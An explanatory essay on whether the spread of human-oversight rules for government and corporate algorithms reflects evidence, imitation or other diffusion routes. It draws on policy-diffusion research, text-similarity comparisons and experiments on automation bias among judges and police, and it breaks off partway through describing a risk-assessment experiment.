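# Do similar human-oversight rules for AI reflect evidence or imitation?

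## What human-oversight rules say and how rules spread

A human-oversight rule is a law, official policy or standard that requires or recommends that a person supervise, review or be able to override an automated system. These systems help officials and companies make decisions with serious consequences, such as who receives welfare benefits, which families a child-protection agency investigates, and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and some American states have such rules, and the bodies that write technical standards recommend much the same thing. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the American states, China, Japan and South Korea for firms that must comply with them. They found a good deal of overlap. The first problem they list is a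 "human oversight paradox", meaning that requirements for human control conflict with the autonomy of the systems being regulated.

Many authorities have settled on human oversight, and whether their agreement is evidence that the safeguard is sound depends on how they reached it. If twenty doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has strong evidence, but if nineteen of them just read and sign the first doctor's note, the patient has only one doctor's opinion. Authorities may likewise have reached the same conclusion independently or copied one another. Some may also have adopted human oversight because a stronger party made it a condition, and others to affirm a principle.

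There is some reason to doubt that human-oversight rules rest on evidence. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it achieves what they want. When official documents do discuss research on people working with algorithms, they mostly express reservations, especially that people rely too heavily on the algorithm.

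### Three forms of the rule

Green collected 41 documents with official mandates or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance from governments or government-appointed bodies, and ten are manuals, policies and court cases about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He identified each document's central principle and sorted the documents into three groups.

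Twenty documents, all of them laws, prohibit or restrict solely automated decisions, which are decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with several exceptions. Laws in Argentina and Kenya also prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Green counts twelve laws in this group that expressly let a person ask for human intervention after an automated decision.

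Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, says that when a decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human". Ten of the fourteen are the documents about American risk scores. One is a manual from Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS score for criminal defendants, which tells staff to override the computed risk when they think it appropriate. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that they would use their own discretion. Green reads these documents as offering discretion as a safety valve for tools that were already under public attack.

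The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law, for example, lets government agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, provided that high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". This wording addresses a weakness in rules that limit only solely automated decisions, which an organisation can avoid, at least on the letter of the law, by having a clerk approve every output. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three components from them: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, must understand how it reaches its outputs, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system's advice.

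Green writes in a footnote that the documents in each group share "notably consistent words and phrases", which made them easier to sort. He connects this to a wider pattern in technology policy, where recent privacy laws have followed the GDPR and California's consumer privacy act, and statements of AI ethics repeat many of the same elements.

The remark is suggestive, but it calls for caution because Green grouped the documents by their central word or phrase, which accounts for some of the likeness within each group. He found them by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy and following up academic literature and news stories, and he kept those that discussed human use or oversight of algorithms. That method suits his purpose, which is to ask whether the oversight these documents call for can work. But it does not count the authorities that considered such a rule and decided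 against it, so the survey cannot show how widespread the agreement is.

The 41 documents also do not represent 41 separate judgements. Of the twenty laws on solely automated decisions, eleven are the GDPR, a companion EU directive on law enforcement, and the national laws by which eight member states and the United Kingdom put the GDPR into effect. The other nine come from elsewhere.

### Three jobs for the overseer

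"Human oversight" also covers different jobs, and drafters do not always make clear which one they mean. Suppose a benefits office uses a score to pick out claims for refusal. A caseworker might decide every claim, using the score as one piece of information. This is roughly the arrangement in Canada's directive and the American sentencing cases. Or a supervisor might let the system run, watch what it does and stop it when something looks wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes this power. Or the system might refuse the claim itself, and a review officer would open the file only if the claimant objected. The right to intervention in Green's twelve laws amounts to this last arrangement.

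These jobs go wrong in different ways. The caseworker may follow the system's output without enough independent scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias that experimenters have found in experts as well as novices. The supervisor may notice a jump in the refusal rate but never see the individual claim that the system got wrong. The review officer sees only the people who complain. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to complain, and those who do have already been harmed and may wait a long time for a remedy.

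Two authorities can therefore both require human oversight but agree on little, and good results from one arrangement are weak evidence for another. Green's figures are a poor guide to the supervisor's job in particular, because he defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which describes the caseworker's job.

### How similar rules come about

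Political scientists use the word convergence for growing similarity between the rules of different jurisdictions, whatever its cause. Policy diffusion is narrower and occurs when one jurisdiction's choice makes another more or less likely to adopt a policy. Gilardi (2016) notes that convergence may prompt a study of diffusion but is not what such a study examines. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, distinguish what governments enact from what happens afterwards, and call the adoption of a programme a poor predictor of its implementation. For example, two countries with the same oversight clause may run their benefits offices very differently.

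Governments can converge without diffusion. In an independent response, jurisdictions reach similar rules separately because they face the same problem. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people opening their umbrellas in a rainstorm, and give the example of an ageing population, which may lead several countries to change their policies without communicating. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, make independent choice their null hypothesis, which a researcher must reject before claiming that governments influenced one another. Holzinger and Knill's strict definition requires that governments not know of each other's choices. Few drafters of AI rules since the GDPR could meet that condition. A weaker version, in which drafters knew of the other rules but would have written the same thing anyway, is more plausible but much harder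 to establish.

A government learns when it adopts a rule after weighing evidence of how the rule worked elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues describe the ideal case as Bayesian updating. A government starts with probabilities spread over several hypotheses about what a policy does, and results from abroad shift those probabilities and usually narrow the spread. In their illustration, an actor favours one hypothesis, finds a rival equally probable after a first batch of data, and settles on the rival after a second. Their real example is bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors better legal redress. Other countries were more likely to sign one in years when such treaties were most strongly associated with inflows of foreign investment. Simmons and colleagues add that a government can learn in this sense and still be wrong, because the results it updates on may be misleading.

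Imitation, which much of the research literature calls emulation, is the adoption of a rule because others have it, without weighing its results. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, define it as "copying the actions of another in order to look like that other", and use examples from childhood to distinguish it from learning. A child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it has learned from the consequences of an action. If the child jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, the child is imitating the brother. As an example among governments, Simmons and colleagues cite Strang and Chang's study of International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries; developing countries had accepted a norm they lacked the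 money to carry out.

Governments imitate one another for various reasons, some of them reasonable. Holzinger and Knill list the wish for legitimacy, the fear of being left behind, a shortage of time, and the fact that copying takes fewer resources than investigating. A government with no other information may go by how many others have already adopted a rule.

In both competition and coercion, a jurisdiction has something to gain or lose apart from the merits of the rule. A jurisdiction responding to competition adopts a rule to win or keep trade and investment. For example, a developing country was much more likely to sign one of the investment treaties when its main rivals for trade and investment had already done so, and the researchers judged this the strongest force behind the treaties' spread. In coercion, a stronger party makes the rule a condition of something a weaker party needs.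 Shipan and Volden give the example of American states that lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway money. The standard international example is International Monetary Fund loans that come with conditions on economic policy, although Simmons and colleagues note an argument that governments often take the loans because they want someone outside to impose the conditions.

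The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad through the pull of the EU market, belongs mostly under this heading. It can work through company practice, when a foreign firm follows the EU rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, or through legislation, when another country writes the rule into its own law. Holzinger and Knill explain why strict product standards might spread. Manufacturers in both strict and lax countries want a single standard, and if the strict countries can lawfully exclude goods that fall short, the strict standard tends to prevail. For rules about how a firm produces its goods, many researchers expect the reverse, with countries loosening their rules towards those of the laxest country.

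The EU AI Act reaches foreign firms that want access to the EU market, as Kyrychenko and colleagues point out. But an oversight rule is only partly a product standard. A developer can build an override button into every copy of a system it sells, but it cannot supply the buyer with a caseworker who has the time and authority to use it. When a parliament borrows EU text, the term "Brussels effect" also doesn't explain its motive. The parliament may want trade, may have studied the results, or may want to look modern.

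Expert networks and international bodies can also reach agreement before most governments have acted. Holzinger and Knill describe networks of specialists who share a training and a view of what counts as evidence, work out a common solution, and take it back to their own countries. The usual example is the community of American economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, whose ideas shaped economic liberalisation in Latin America. Simmons and colleagues caution that the governments that sent their officials to Chicago may have done so because they already wanted liberal policies. International organisations may promote a model through recommendations and league tables, or turn it into a legal obligation, which Holzinger and Knill treat separately as harmonisation.

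Sociologists have found similar forces acting on organisations. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) starts from the paradox that people acting rationally make their organisations more and more alike as they try to change them. It distinguishes coercive processes (pressure from bodies on which the organisation depends), mimetic processes (copying) and normative processes (the shared standards of a profession). In Holzinger and Knill's account of the theory, copying is especially likely when people understand an innovation poorly and its consequences are still unclear. Regulators writing their first AI rules were in roughly that position.

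### Evidence or imitation

Similar oversight rules can reflect both evidence and imitation. Learning is one of the ways rules spread, so proof that one government took its rule from another does not show that it ignored the evidence. It may have looked abroad to find some. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning and imitation are hard to separate in practice, because officials with limited time study the countries they already know or admire, and learning of that kind drifts towards imitation. They describe a study by Lee and Strang of cuts in public-sector employment among wealthy countries. Governments there responded to evidence that downsizing had helped an economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. They were learning, but they weighed the evidence according to a prevailing doctrine.

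Shipan and Volden's own study shows how easily an observer can mistake one route for another. They followed the adoption of antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Before they allowed for other routes, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction in a given year if the nearest bigger city had it, which looks like strong imitation. Once they allowed for those routes, the estimated effect shrank by more than half, to odds about 58 per cent higher. Most of the drop came from allowing for learning, which they measured by the share of a state's population living under similar local laws.

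That measure assumes that widely adopted policies work, an assumption that fits human-oversight rules poorly. Shipan and Volden could treat wide adoption as a chance to learn from success because cities seldom repealed antismoking laws and public-health studies had found that the laws worked. They say that if evidence of success were limited, it would be harder to tell what cities were learning from one another. Human oversight of algorithms is much closer to that situation. On Green's reading, the great majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the rules require, so an official who counts adopters may learn only how widely the rules have spread, not whether they work.

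A country may also adopt an oversight rule for reasons other than evidence or imitation, such as keeping its access to a market or meeting a treaty obligation. The data protection laws from which the European rule descends are an example. Lofgren and Webster, in *Policy Innovation, Convergence and Divergence*, conclude that the EU's 1995 directive on data protection was both coercive and voluntary. Member states had to implement it, but they had also spent five years bargaining over its contents, and one legal scholar they cite regards the result as a patchwork of existing national laws. Neither evidence nor imitation describes that process very well, and neither describes the American risk-score manuals if Green is right that human discretion serves there to protect a contested product and to shift responsibility onto the staff who use it.

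Even clear evidence that governments copied a rule would not settle whether the rule is good. Some cities that copied a bigger neighbour's smoking restrictions without much thought ended up with laws that public-health research supports. Governments that reason independently may also all make the same mistake, particularly if they share an untested belief about how well people catch a machine's errors. How a rule spread matters to judging its merits only when someone cites the number of adopters as a reason to trust it.

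Finally, an oversight rule may rest on a value and make no claim about results. Green observes that policymakers invoke human rights and dignity when they call for human oversight, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Someone can believe that a person facing a grave decision is owed another person's judgement without believing that this judgement will be more accurate than the machine's. Experiments on error rates would not refute that view, and legislators who hold it would not be careless to leave such evidence out of a statute. But legislators often make claims about results too. In proposing the AI Act, the European Commission called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks" to fundamental rights and safety, and whether it mitigates them is a factual question. The appeal to dignity also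 depends partly on facts, because a clerk who approves every output unread does not give the claimant another person's judgement.

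## How to tell copying from independent judgement

Researchers cannot directly observe how legislatures reach their decisions, so they must infer why two jurisdictions have similar rules. For human-oversight rules, five kinds of evidence are useful: the wording of the rules, the timing of their adoption, contacts between the drafters, the reasons the drafters gave, and how each government responded to new findings. Independent response, learning and imitation should each produce a different pattern in this evidence.

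| Check | Independent response | Learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same idea in different words, fitted to local law | Borrowed text, altered where it worked badly elsewhere | Borrowed text, oddities included |
| Timing | Adoption follows a local problem, or a shock that hit everyone | Adoption comes after results from elsewhere | Adoption comes soon after a prominent jurisdiction's, before there are results |
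| Contacts between drafters | None that mattered | Drafters ask how the rule worked | Drafters ask for the text |
| Stated reasons | Local cases and inquiries | Results from other places | The fact that others have the rule |
| Response to new evidence | The government reacts to its own experience | The government amends or drops a rule that fails elsewhere | The government keeps the rule until those it follows change theirs |

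Competition and coercion can produce the same wording and timing as imitation. A parliament that needs a trade agreement by a certain date may copy its partner's text quickly and word for word. The contacts and stated reasons should show the difference, because competition or coercion would probably involve negotiators, a deadline, or a condition attached to money or market access. All five checks can mislead, so a verdict on any rule needs support from several.

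### Wording

Lawyers have long compared texts by eye, and software can now compare hundreds at a time. In *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts*, Nawaro and Słok-Wódkowska (2024) study regional trade agreements, whose drafters borrow ideas from earlier treaties, paraphrase them or copy their text. The researchers split treaty articles into units, from short runs of characters to long runs of words, and measure how much these units overlap to find out who writes the rules and who copies them.

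A reader can do the simplest version by hand. The GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Canada's directive says that "the final decision must be made by a human". The GDPR clause contains eleven different words ("to" occurs twice) and the Canadian clause nine. They share three, "be", "a" and "decision", and together they contain 17 different words. Jaccard distance is 1 minus the shared items divided by all the items:

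Jaccard distance = 1 − 3/17 ≈ 0.82

Two texts with exactly the same words have a distance of 0, and two with no words in common have a distance of 1.

Cosine distance also takes account of how often each word occurs. Each clause becomes a list of counts, with one entry for every word in either clause. Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the results gives 3, because each of the three shared words occurs once in both clauses. We then divide this total by the "length" of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The length is √14 for the GDPR clause, in which ten words occur once and "to" occurs twice, and √9 for the Canadian clause.

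Cosine distance = 1 − 3/(√14 × √9) ≈ 0.73

In long documents, the cosine figure is usually well below the Jaccard figure, because words such as "the" and "of" occur very often in both texts and weigh heavily in the sum.

The example also shows some weaknesses of comparing single words. Two of the three shared words are "be" and "a", which are no evidence of where either clause came from. Both measures also ignore word order, so the nonsensical "a human must be made by the final decision" is at distance 0 from the Canadian clause. Researchers therefore often count short word sequences instead. The GDPR clause has eleven two-word sequences and the Canadian clause eight, with none in common, so the Jaccard distance rises to 1. Sequences are better at detecting borrowed phrases, but they also match ordinary legal idiom. Washington State's "subject to meaningful human review" shares "subject to"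 with the GDPR clause, as do many statutes on other topics.

Neither measure captures meaning. Deleting the "not" from the GDPR clause reverses the right, but the two versions have a Jaccard distance of only 0.09. Conversely, clauses with the same purpose can look unrelated. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. Some registers had an entry for "human review required" and others for "human intervention". The paper treated both as the same item, although the labels share only the word "human" and have a Jaccard distance of 0.75.

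A measure of the distance between two texts means little without comparison pairs whose history is already known. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024), a set of slides by a lawyer and an Oxford researcher, includes such pairs in its study of whether the world's data protection laws are converging on the EU's.

| Pair of texts | Relationship | Jaccard | Cosine |
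|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Known copying | .541 | .147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Known influence | .632 | .162 |
| US Copyright Act 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne 1710 | Known influence | .768 | .420 |
| Italian and US rules of evidence, 1988 | Known influence | .921 | .710 |
| US and German tax rules | Unrelated | .926 | .795 |
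| Data protection laws, average pair | Under study | .752 | .386 |

On both measures, two data protection laws are, on average, slightly more alike than the first American copyright act and its British model. McNicholas and Crum report that the texts are becoming more alike as more jurisdictions adopt a simplified EU-style template, and that near-copies are more common than ever before. They also find more resemblance among regional neighbours than continued convergence on the EU originals. For example, Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both list the administration of justice among the lawful grounds for using personal data, which the GDPR does not list as a separate ground. A shared peculiarity like this is better evidence of borrowing than a shared consent ground, which almost any drafter would think of.

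A large Jaccard distance does not rule out influence, however. American law influenced the Italian rules of evidence, yet their Jaccard distance is almost the same as that of the unrelated tax rules. The two measures also give very different estimates of how common near-copies are. McNicholas and Crum count a pair as similar if its Jaccard distance is below .69 or its cosine distance is below .2. The Jaccard test finds that 14 per cent of pairs of data protection laws are similar, while the cosine test finds 1.4 per cent. The slides do not explain the choice of cut-offs, the length of the word sequences or the treatment of laws written in different languages, any of which could change these results.

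The benchmarks also don't carry over to other kinds of material. Das and Guha compared registers by checking which of 23 possible fields each one contained. The average pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.53, which is a distance of 0.47. This is not evidence of copying, even though it is closer than India's copied Companies Act on McNicholas and Crum's scale. Every register names the system and the organisation responsible for it because a register could hardly be useful otherwise, and with only 23 possible fields, any two registers will overlap a good deal.

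Shared vocabulary creates a similar problem for oversight clauses. There are only so many ways to write that a person must review an automated decision, and drafters read one another's work. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions and describes them as often borrowing and refining each other's language. Close wording can show that drafters borrowed a text, but not whether anyone examined the rule's results before adopting it.

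### Timing

McNicholas and Crum consider timing as well as wording. They define learning as taking account of the outcomes of other jurisdictions' laws, including the cost and the economic, political and privacy effects. Legislators imitate when they copy a law "without waiting to observe outcomes". Under these definitions, the time between one adoption and the next is evidence of whether legislators were learning or imitating.

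McNicholas and Crum use two measures of how quickly laws spread. The first is the average number of years separating the laws in the four most similar pairs. For data protection this is 3.5 years, whether similarity is measured by cosine or Jaccard distance. For 20 gaming compacts (agreements about gambling) it is between eight and nine years, and for ten bills of rights with a shared legal origin it is 28 years by cosine distance and 38.5 by Jaccard. The second measure is the share of time spent in "stasis", apparently meaning periods when nobody adopted a new rule. Data protection spent 13.5 per cent of its history in stasis, or about seven of its 52 years, compared with 52 per cent for hospital patient-classification systems and 76 per cent for gaming compacts. McNicholas and Crum conclude that emulation, rather than learning, appears to drive many new data protection laws. Their reasoning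 seems to be that governments waiting for results would have left longer gaps.

That is plausible for near-copies adopted within a few years of each other, but it is weak evidence about the rest. The 148 adoptions in the stasis count would make more than 10,000 possible pairs, and the first measure uses the four closest. McNicholas and Crum do not say in the slides how long a gap must be to count as stasis. More importantly, a government can learn without a worldwide pause. A parliament legislating in 2015 could study twenty years of experience with a law from 1995, whatever its neighbours did in 2014.

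Even a short gap between laws may leave time for some learning. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in October 1970, and other German states had followed by 1973. *Computers and Privacy*, an appendix to an American government report of that year, attributes the acts in Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg to "the experience of Hesse". There was some experience to consult, because Hesse's data protection commissioner published activity reports in 1972 and March 1973. The appendix sums up the commissioner's record as "mild philosophical frustration, punctuated by occasional practical victories". The dates don't show whether legislators in the other states read the reports.

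Countries may also adopt rules quickly because of outside pressure. McNicholas and Crum list economic pressure as a possible cause of convergence, including the EU's adequacy decisions, which allow personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection the EU accepts. They expect this route to produce the closest convergence. A country seeking such a decision has good reason to copy EU text quickly, and its legislators may be thinking mainly about trade.

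A more basic objection is that governments can adopt the same policy in clusters without ever looking at each other. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows this with a two-period model. In the first period, each government decides whether to keep its existing policy or try a new one. It knows where both policies stand ideologically but not how well the new one works. A government that tries the new policy finds out, and in the second period it can keep the policy or go back. In one version, governments learn only from their own trials, while in the other they also see the results of everyone else's.

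The two versions are similar enough that governments acting alone could have produced much of the accepted evidence for diffusion. Suppose several governments automate their benefits offices at about the same time, each tries an oversight rule, and each finds it tolerable. A map of adoptions would show a cluster of similar governments with similar rules, although none had influenced another. Researchers could look for one difference between the versions. A government that can watch others has less reason to go first, because it can let another government take the risk of failure.

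Comparing launch dates can also be inconclusive. Das and Guha tested whether registers launched within two years of each other were more alike than registers launched further apart. The 82 pairs close in time had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for the other 38. When they repeatedly shuffled the launch years among the registers at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18 per cent of the time, so the test gives no good evidence that registers launched together resemble each other. It does not rule out copying either, since a government may copy a register that is five years old.

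### Contacts between drafters

The puzzle about oversight rules has a close precedent in early data protection. In the early 1970s, committees in Britain and the United States each considered what to do about computerised records, and each produced a short list of principles. Bygrave (2013), in *Transatlantic Tensions on Data Privacy*, calls the lists "remarkably similar". He says the committees worked at the same time but independently, and that it is impossible to tell whether or how one influenced the other.

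The British committee, chaired by Sir Kenneth Younger, published its report on 12 July 1972 (Hansard, 1972). Its ten principles for organisations included holding information for a specific purpose, collecting no more than necessary, telling people what information is held about them, and correcting mistakes. The American committee, which advised the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in 1973. That report contains five principles, including a ban on secret record systems, a right to see and correct one's own record, and a limit on using information for new purposes.

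The text measures do not help much here. The British and American lists both restrict the use of information for purposes other than the original one. The British principle, as the American report prints it, has 19 different words and the American one has 29, and they share ten. That gives a Jaccard distance of 0.74 and a cosine distance of 0.47, not far from McNicholas and Crum's figures for the American copyright act and its British model. The comparison is rough, because it sets single words in two sentences against whole legal texts. But a researcher who relied on it might well conclude that the Americans had borrowed the principle, when two committees writing about the same problem in ordinary English could have produced the resemblance.

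The American report shows that the committee knew about the British work. According to the preface, the committee reviewed reports by similar commissions in Canada, Great Britain and Sweden, and the appendix on other countries prints all ten British principles. "Independently" is therefore too strong if it means that the Americans were unaware of the British report. But they began meeting in the spring of 1972, before that report came out, and could already have settled on their main ideas. World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Resource* describes an archive, published by Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley Law, with transcripts of six of the committee's meetings and a 1972 memo that first outlined its principles. If the memo predates July, it would be strong evidence that the Americans did not take the outline from the published British report.

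Later data protection codes are easier to interpret because contact between their drafters is on record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a data protection convention in 1981. Bygrave reports that the two drafting committees worked closely together and that the core principles of their texts largely mirror each other. Counting both codes as independent endorsements would therefore overstate the support for those principles.

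Bennett (1992), in *Regulating Privacy*, compared the data protection laws of the United States, Britain, West Germany and Sweden. As Bygrave summarises the book, Bennett considered five hypotheses for why countries' policies had converged:

- Policymakers perceived similar threats from the technology, which pushed them towards similar solutions.
- They wanted to draw lessons from earlier laws abroad, or to emulate them.
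- A small international network of experts agreed on the right policy.
- International organisations such as the OECD worked to harmonise national rules.
- Other countries' actions forced a country to adopt certain policies, which Bennett calls "penetration".

Bennett found that none of these hypotheses was an adequate explanation alone, but that together they explained a good deal. His list fits oversight rules fairly well, except that the second hypothesis combines lesson-drawing and emulation, which need to be separated to judge whether agreement is evidence. The hypotheses can also all be true of one country at different stages. For example, experts might agree on a principle, an international body might publish it, and a government might then adopt the published text because its trading partners had done so.

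Das and Guha argue that similarity and geographical clusters are at most consistent with diffusion, and that naming a mechanism requires evidence of relationships between adopters. Their examples are direct borrowing of a template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, and policymakers' own design decisions. Sometimes the borrower supplies the evidence, as when Wisconsin's guidance on AI in schools labels material as "borrowed from" Washington State's. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) use this case in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* to illustrate acknowledged adoption.

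Contact between officials is an unreliable sign of copying. Two officials may attend the same conference without influencing each other, and a drafter may copy a clause from a website without ever speaking to its author. Das and Guha also warn that governments often adapt what they borrow, by taking some features, combining several models or reinterpreting an idea to suit local administration. As a result, a borrowed rule may look quite unlike its source. Contact does not establish motive either, because an official who wants evidence and one who wants a quick draft may both call the same colleague.

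### Stated reasons

Official explanations are the most direct evidence of motive, but officials write them for an audience. A minister who copied a foreign rule may present it as a response to local needs, or cite a foreign evaluation that nobody in the ministry read before the decision. Reasons are more convincing when they are specific, especially when they include unwelcome findings. A government has probably weighed the evidence if it reports where a rule fell short elsewhere and explains what it changed as a result. A reference to "international best practice" is a much weaker sign that it did so.

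The British and American privacy committees disagreed about enforcement. Britain's Younger committee considered proposing legislation, decided that the draft bills were too restrictive for the level of threat it saw, and asked the computer industry to adopt its principles voluntarily. The American committee wanted a federal code with criminal penalties and civil remedies. This disagreement shows that, whatever the Americans took from the British list, they came to their own view on enforcement. Two governments with nearly identical oversight clauses may likewise have thought separately about who should enforce them and what should happen to an agency that breaks them.

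The lack of cited evidence that Green found is harder to interpret. It counts against the idea that legislatures learned from documented evidence, but it does not establish imitation, since a legislature may have acted on a local scandal or on principle. Statutes in many countries also give few reasons of any kind, so a researcher has to check committee reports, consultation papers and debates before concluding that nobody gave any.

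### Response to new evidence

A government's actions after adopting an oversight rule can reveal more about its reasons than its earlier claims do. If it adopted the rule because it believed the rule reduced errors, good evidence that overseers miss errors should lead it to reconsider, whereas if it was imitating other jurisdictions, that evidence should make little difference until they change course. Gilardi describes a corresponding pattern at the time of adoption, when a government that is learning from others is more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere. A researcher therefore needs some record of success and failure as well as a list of adopters.

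Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, tested a version of this idea with a computer simulation. He arranged 49 imaginary states in a square grid and gave each a choice between two policies, one more effective than the other. All began with the worse policy and could switch, or switch back, over ten rounds. In one scenario, the states judged the policies only by their own experience. In the other, they gave more weight to their neighbours' experience. The results supported Volden and colleagues' warning that researchers who rely on clusters of adoption may see influence where there was none. Reversals were a safer sign of influence, because Adam found that reversals without a change in political conditions were characteristic of the scenario in which states learned from one another.

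Real governments sometimes reverse themselves in this way. Adam's examples include Bavaria, where a conservative coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. But repealing an oversight rule would be awkward for most politicians, who would have to explain why they were removing a human being from decisions about people's lives. They may also have little reason to repeal a rule that agencies barely follow. A lack of repeals is therefore weak evidence of imitation. Amendments are more informative, such as when a government adds requirements for training, time or authority after research shows that reviewers defer to the system. Researchers would still have to establish that the findings prompted the change, since a court ruling or a scandal at home could have done so instead.

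A government that adopted oversight for the sake of human dignity may also reasonably keep the rule after poor results on error rates. McNicholas and Crum count political effects, not just success at preventing mistakes, among the outcomes that a learning legislature may consider. By that definition, a government that adopts an oversight clause after seeing that such a clause calmed public criticism elsewhere has learned from experience, but not about whether the overseers catch errors.

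## What experiments show about human overseers

To judge whether lawmakers had good grounds for requiring human oversight when they voted, we need to know what researchers had tested and found by then.

Supporters of human oversight make three separate claims. The first is that overseers catch a system's errors. The second, more cautious claim is that overseers catch errors if they have enough time, suitable training and information of their own. The third is that a human decision-maker secures accountability or respects the dignity of the person affected, whatever the error rate. Nearly all the experiments measure accuracy or bias, so they bear on the first two claims. Few researchers have varied the conditions of oversight in a working office, and accountability and dignity have received much less attention.

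### Warnings from the cockpit

Engineers and psychologists studied people supervising machines long before welfare agencies began to score claims. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on what she called the ironies of automation for the point that automating some parts of a task can make the remaining parts harder and weaken the operator's skills. In a benefits office, for example, a system might settle the easy claims and leave the difficult ones to caseworkers who get less and less practice on ordinary files.

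Later researchers described two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Green cites Skitka and colleagues (1999) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for both, and Skitka and colleagues for the warning that automation may simply replace one set of errors with another. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, give the example of pilots in highly automated cockpits, who tend to rely on automated cues when they should be looking for information themselves.

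People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make errors, even when the tool is more accurate than they are. Green cites studies from 1995, 1999 and 2015 in which people discounted accurate recommendations or relied on inaccurate ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the right answer on the spot, and algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting which students will do well or which defendants will miss a court date.

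When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, published research had shown for years that people supervise automated systems unreliably. But much of it concerned cockpits, control rooms and sales forecasts, and a lawmaker could reasonably have doubted that it applied to a loan officer or a judge. Most of the evidence from courts and public agencies came later.

### Judges, police and risk scores

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consult a risk score whenever they decide on release before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an analysis in which the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 per cent of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then gradually fell back towards its old level. Green lists similar findings from several other American jurisdictions, where judges often detained defendants whom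 the tool had recommended releasing.

These judges were not rubber-stamping the scores, but it is harder to say whether their overrides were mistakes, because once a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled or committed a crime if released. Green counts the overrides as harmful because they raised detention rates, which the tools were supposed to reduce. A judge who disagreed with that goal would not accept the criticism.

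The evidence on race is more troubling, though mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Albright, which found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after the state introduced the tool, partly because judges in whiter counties followed it more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. However, the analysis that Green and Chen describe found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky.

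Police officers have erred in the other direction. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The officers were supposed to oversee the system and, like the judges, had full authority to disagree with it, so authority alone does not produce good oversight.

Green and Chen could check every forecast in their experiment against a known outcome because they used records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. They trained a model on these records to predict who would be rearrested or fail to appear, using five facts about each person, such as age and number of prior arrests. When comparing a defendant who broke the terms of release with one who did not, the model ranked the violator as riskier about 67 per cent of the time, which is similar to commercial tools.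 In June 2018, 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk for each one. The control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw the model's estimate.

The researchers scored each prediction with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

Reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A participant who put the risk at 10 per cent would score 0.99 if the defendant complied and 0.19 if not. A cautious answer of 50 per cent would score 0.75 either way. Participants received bonus payments in proportion to their scores, so they had a reason to give honest estimates.

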